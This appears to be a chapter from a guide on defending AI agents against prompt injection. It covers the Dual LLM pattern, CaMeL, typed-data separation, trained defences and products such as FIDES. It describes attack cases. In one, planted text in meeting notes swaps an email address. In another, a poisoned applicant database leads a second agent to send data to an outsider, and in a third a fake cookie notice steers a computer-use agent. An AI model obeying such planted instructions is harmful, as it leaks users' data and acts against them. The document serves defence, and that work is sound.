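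## Restricting what a file can tell a model: typed data and CaMeL

Checks on the invoice agent's payment request take effect only after a model has read the stranger's text. A developer can also keep that text away from the model that decides what to do. If that model needs something from the document, the developer can choose which parts reach it and in what form.

### Two models and a controller

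*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed splitting an assistant into two models. The privileged model has the tools and takes instructions only from trusted sources, mainly the user. The quarantined model reads emails, web pages and files but has no tools, and Willison assumes it could "go rogue at any moment".

Ordinary software, which Willison calls the controller, sits between the privileged and quarantined models. Suppose a user asks for a summary of their latest email. The privileged model requests the email, and the controller stores it under a name such as $VAR1. When the privileged model requests a summary of $VAR1, the controller gives the text to the quarantined model and stores the reply as $VAR2. The privileged model then has the controller display $VAR2. The user sees the summary, but the privileged model never receives it, so an instruction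 in the email can corrupt the summary but doesn't reach a model that could act on it.

Willison allows one exception, when the quarantined model only has to sort text into a fixed set of categories. The controller can then check that the answer is one of them and pass it on. When it makes this check, it works as a LangSec recogniser for a very small language.

Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text through undoes the protection. An attacker could also use a summary to persuade the user to paste private data into a website.

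### How CaMeL works

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind found another gap. Willison (2025) explains it with their example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The privileged model plans the right steps, but the quarantined model has to find the address. Text planted in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead, so the assistant sends the document to the attacker.

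To close this gap, Debenedetti and colleagues built CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", and described it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). An invoice agent based on it would work like this:

1. The privileged model receives the company's request, such as "enter the attached invoice for payment", and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. It hasn't seen the invoice and never will.
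2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It calls the PDF parser and stores the text in a variable.
3. Where the plan needs a value from that text, the interpreter asks the quarantined model for it in a set format.
4. The interpreter tags each value with its source and with who may read it. Anything derived from a value inherits these tags, so an account number from the PDF stays marked as the stranger's.
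5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that inspects the arguments and their tags and allows or refuses the call. A payment policy could refuse any account number that came from an attachment.

A sentence in the PDF can't add a step, because the privileged model wrote all the steps before anyone opened the file. It can still change a value, so someone has to write and maintain policies good enough to catch that. When a policy can't settle a case, the system can ask the user, who may approve carelessly, as under Meta's rule.

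CaMeL also doesn't replace a sandbox for the parser, since an attacker who takes over a PDF library running in the interpreter's process could presumably change the tags or skip the policy.

### Results on AgentDojo

Most tests of CaMeL use AgentDojo, a simulated office with 97 ordinary tasks in areas such as email and banking, and attacks planted in the data that tools return. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) adapts AgentDojo so that several agents share each task, and tests each model against 949 attacks with and without CaMeL. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

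| Model | Without CaMeL | With CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% |

They switched CaMeL's policies off, so the improvement comes from fixing the plan in advance.

Ilia Shumailov, one of CaMeL's creators, co-authored this study, but researchers with competing systems also found that CaMeL stops attacks. *SecureClaw* (2026) reran CaMeL's released code, and none of 629 attacks succeeded. In *AutoDojo* (2026), Ma, Li and colleagues tested ten defences, including one that several of them had built, against attacks that adapt to the defence. They judged CaMeL the most effective overall.

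The bottom rows of the table are less informative about CaMeL. Flash Lite completed only 28% of the ordinary tasks, so it may also have been too weak to carry out the attackers' tasks. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack unaided, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading this as general immunity, because adaptive attackers in a large competition found successful attacks against every leading model. The strongest models probably now resist AgentDojo's fixed attacks too easily for the benchmark to show how much protection CaMeL adds.

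### What CaMeL costs

An agent with CaMeL finishes fewer tasks. On a separate set of industrial maintenance tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues measured an average drop in completion rate of 21.6 percentage points, or 13.4 for the two strongest models. Most failures happened because the privileged model had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. CaMeL can follow only the paths already in its program, so it cannot add a step it turns out to need halfway through, as an ordinary agent can.

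Competitors report larger losses. In the *SecureClaw* re-run, CaMeL completed 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, against 59 for SecureClaw. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found that CaMeL completed 18 of 48 tasks with policy checks on. Competitors have little reason to tune a rival system, and CaMeL needs tuning. Its privileged model writes the code that handles a tool's output before seeing any of that output, so Peters-Gill and colleagues first had to add the output format to every tool's description. The competitors' figures on attacks are therefore more convincing than their figures on usefulness.

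CaMeL also uses more tokens. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that it uses 2.82 times the input tokens and 2.73 times the output tokens of an unprotected agent for the median AgentDojo task. For an agent that handles 200 invoices a day, the extra tokens are probably a smaller problem than the unfinished tasks.

### Attacks that a fixed plan leaves open

In every attack that still succeeded in the multi-agent test, one agent copied text from a tool's output into its instructions to another agent, whose privileged model treated the whole message as coming from its user. In a demonstration, text planted in a database of job applicants caused a second agent to email the applicants' details to an outsider. Each agent was running CaMeL correctly. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by giving agents a separate channel for data and having the interpreter reject any instruction that depends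 on a tool's output, after which no attack succeeded.

A stranger can also influence which part of a plan runs. If the plan pays invoices under $500 and sends larger ones to a manager, a supplier can choose between the two by changing the total, but can't add a third option.

Choices like this can also make the tags wrong. Suppose a plan starts with "approved = yes" and changes it to "no" if the invoice mentions a dispute. If the invoice doesn't mention one, the line that changes the value never runs, and "yes" may keep its trusted tag even though the value depended on the invoice's contents. Garby and colleagues pointed out this type of error in CaMeL's interpreter, and Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that their extension inherits it.

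Because the plan exists before anything happens, software can check it in advance. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) converts the plan into a finite-state machine and tests whether every path through it obeys a rule. A company could require a comparison with the purchase order before any payment, for example. If a path breaks the rule, the checker returns that path as a counterexample, and the privileged model tries to repair the plan. The check treats loops cautiously, so it may reject some safe plans, and rules about actual amounts can only be checked when the plan runs. According to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), CaMeL's use of Python makes such analysis harder because a variable's type can change while a program runs.

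### Passing on numbers and choices instead of text

CaMeL's privileged model can't use a document's contents when it decides what to do. In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob and colleagues (2025) let it receive limited information from the document by extending Willison's exception for fixed categories. Their quarantined model may pass on four types of data: whole numbers, decimal numbers, true-or-false values, and choices from a list the developer wrote in advance. Constrained decoding enforces the format. Any other text must stay in variables that the privileged model can't read.

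Jacob and colleagues built three agents this way. The shopping agent receives two scores from 0 to 10 for each product review, one for how favourable it is and one for how relevant, and uses the medians. The calendar agent receives a list of proposed meeting times from a fixed set of slots. The bug-fixing agent receives a category of bug and the numbers of the suspicious files and lines.

| Agent | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, defended | Attacks succeeded, undefended | Attacks succeeded, defended |
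|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The zeros are limited evidence, because Jacob and colleagues tried only one fixed attack text per agent. A better reason to trust the design is that a score from 0 to 10 cannot contain an instruction. The task results are more informative. The shopping and scheduling agents performed as well as before, but the bug-fixing agent lost about a third of its successes, because a bug report's explanation often matters as much as the bug's location.

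### An invoice in typed fields

Suppose the quarantined model passes on an invoice's total as a decimal with at most ten digits. The field then has 10^10 possible values and carries at most

log2(10^10) ≈ 33 bits,

which is about as much as four characters of plain text at 8 bits each. A sentence doesn't fit. Limits on length are necessary, though, because a list of 100 such numbers could hold as much information as roughly 400 characters. Jacob and colleagues cap the length of lists for this reason, in case an attacker encodes a message in them.

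A supplier's name is harder to restrict. A 60-character free-text field has room for a short command, and companies can call themselves almost anything, so no grammar for company names would reliably exclude commands. The developer can instead have the quarantined model choose from the company's list of approved suppliers. With 400 suppliers, the answer carries fewer than 9 bits of information. If the supplier is unknown, the model returns "not on the list" and a person looks at the invoice.

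A value can match one of these types and still be wrong. If an invoice total of $1,000 is misread as 1,000,000, as the figure in the budget spreadsheet was, the result is still a valid decimal. CaMeL's tag would correctly record that the number came from the supplier's file, but that wouldn't reveal the misreading either. An upper limit of 50,000 would catch this error but not a total of 1,000 misread as 10,000, so the agent's software still has to compare the total with the purchase order.

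### Training a model to respect a data channel

Developers can also try to train a single model to ignore instructions in data. StruQ, an early method from 2024, uses reserved markers to separate instructions from data. A filter removes these markers from incoming text so that an attacker can't forge the boundary, and the training examples include some with injected instructions that the model should ignore.

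*SecAlign* (2024) keeps the markers but trains the model on preferences between answers. In one example, the user asks for a Python function, and the data includes a description of one that tests for prime numbers, followed by the question "Do dinosaurs exist?" Training teaches the model to prefer writing the function over discussing dinosaurs. A program can generate these examples by joining existing texts, without hand labelling. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) describes SecAlign as nearly completely successful against the attacks in its original tests. In adaptive tests, where attackers adjust to the defence, trained defences of this kind have generally been much weaker than their first results suggested.

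Later work includes Meta SecAlign, which applies the approach to a general-purpose model, and a model by Zhang and colleagues that labels every token with its source. Unlike CaMeL, training lets the model read whole documents and change its plans, but it offers no guarantee, as the NCSC pointed out. The two approaches can also be combined, because a trained model would return fewer false values when used as the quarantined model.

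### Tasks that resist typing

Ma and colleagues classify tasks by how much the user leaves to outside content. "Pay the bill in this file" specifies the action and leaves only the values to the file, so it suits CaMeL and typed fields. "Do all the tasks on my to-do list" also leaves the actions to the content, and no short list of types covers everything a to-do list might include. With no defence, attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 87.5% of the time on tasks that left the action open, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% on the two more precise classes. Success rates were much lower with some defences that restrict an agent's tools, but partly because, on many of the open tasks, these defences allowed the agent only to read, which also prevented it from completing the task.

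Open-ended summaries are also hard to restrict to typed data, because a useful summary is free text. A two-model system can handle "summarise this contract" by showing the summary to the user without letting the privileged model read it, although the summary may be wrong or deceptive. It can't handle "read this contract and do what it requires of us", because the privileged model would need to read the summary to choose its next step.

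Agents that operate a computer through its screen have a similar difficulty, because they normally look at the screen before every click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the privileged model plan for many possible screens in advance. The plans averaged about 41 tool calls, compared with 5 in AgentDojo. The protected agent retained up to 57% of a leading model's performance with five attempts at each task, but 28% with one. A fake cookie notice could also steer the agent into a branch of the plan that suited the attacker.

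Garby and colleagues recover some of the lost tasks by letting programmers mark points where an untrusted value may count as trusted, for instance after the user confirms it. Each point reduces security by a measured amount.

### Use in products

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that research since 2024 has converged on enforcing security outside the model. Microsoft has released one such system, FIDES, to developers who build agents as part of its Agent Framework, which it announced in May 2026 in *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent*. FIDES labels content as trusted or untrusted and as public or private, and the labels follow the content through tool calls.

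The design behind FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), also records a value's type, so a policy can restrict a yes-or-no answer less than free text. Unlike CaMeL, FIDES calls its planning model again at every step, which is more flexible but can use many more tokens. In Foerster and colleagues' computer-use tests, FIDES used 29.6 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent, and CaMeL used 1.88 times as many.

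The User Alignment Critic in Google's Chrome is a looser version of the two-model pattern and CaMeL, which partly inspired it, according to Parker (2025) in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*. It is a separate model that receives only a description of each proposed action and can veto it. The main planning model still reads web pages, so a page can influence what it proposes, and the critic may miss a wrong detail in a plausible action. Chrome's agent is also supposed to pause before a purchase or payment and ask the user to approve it or complete it themselves.
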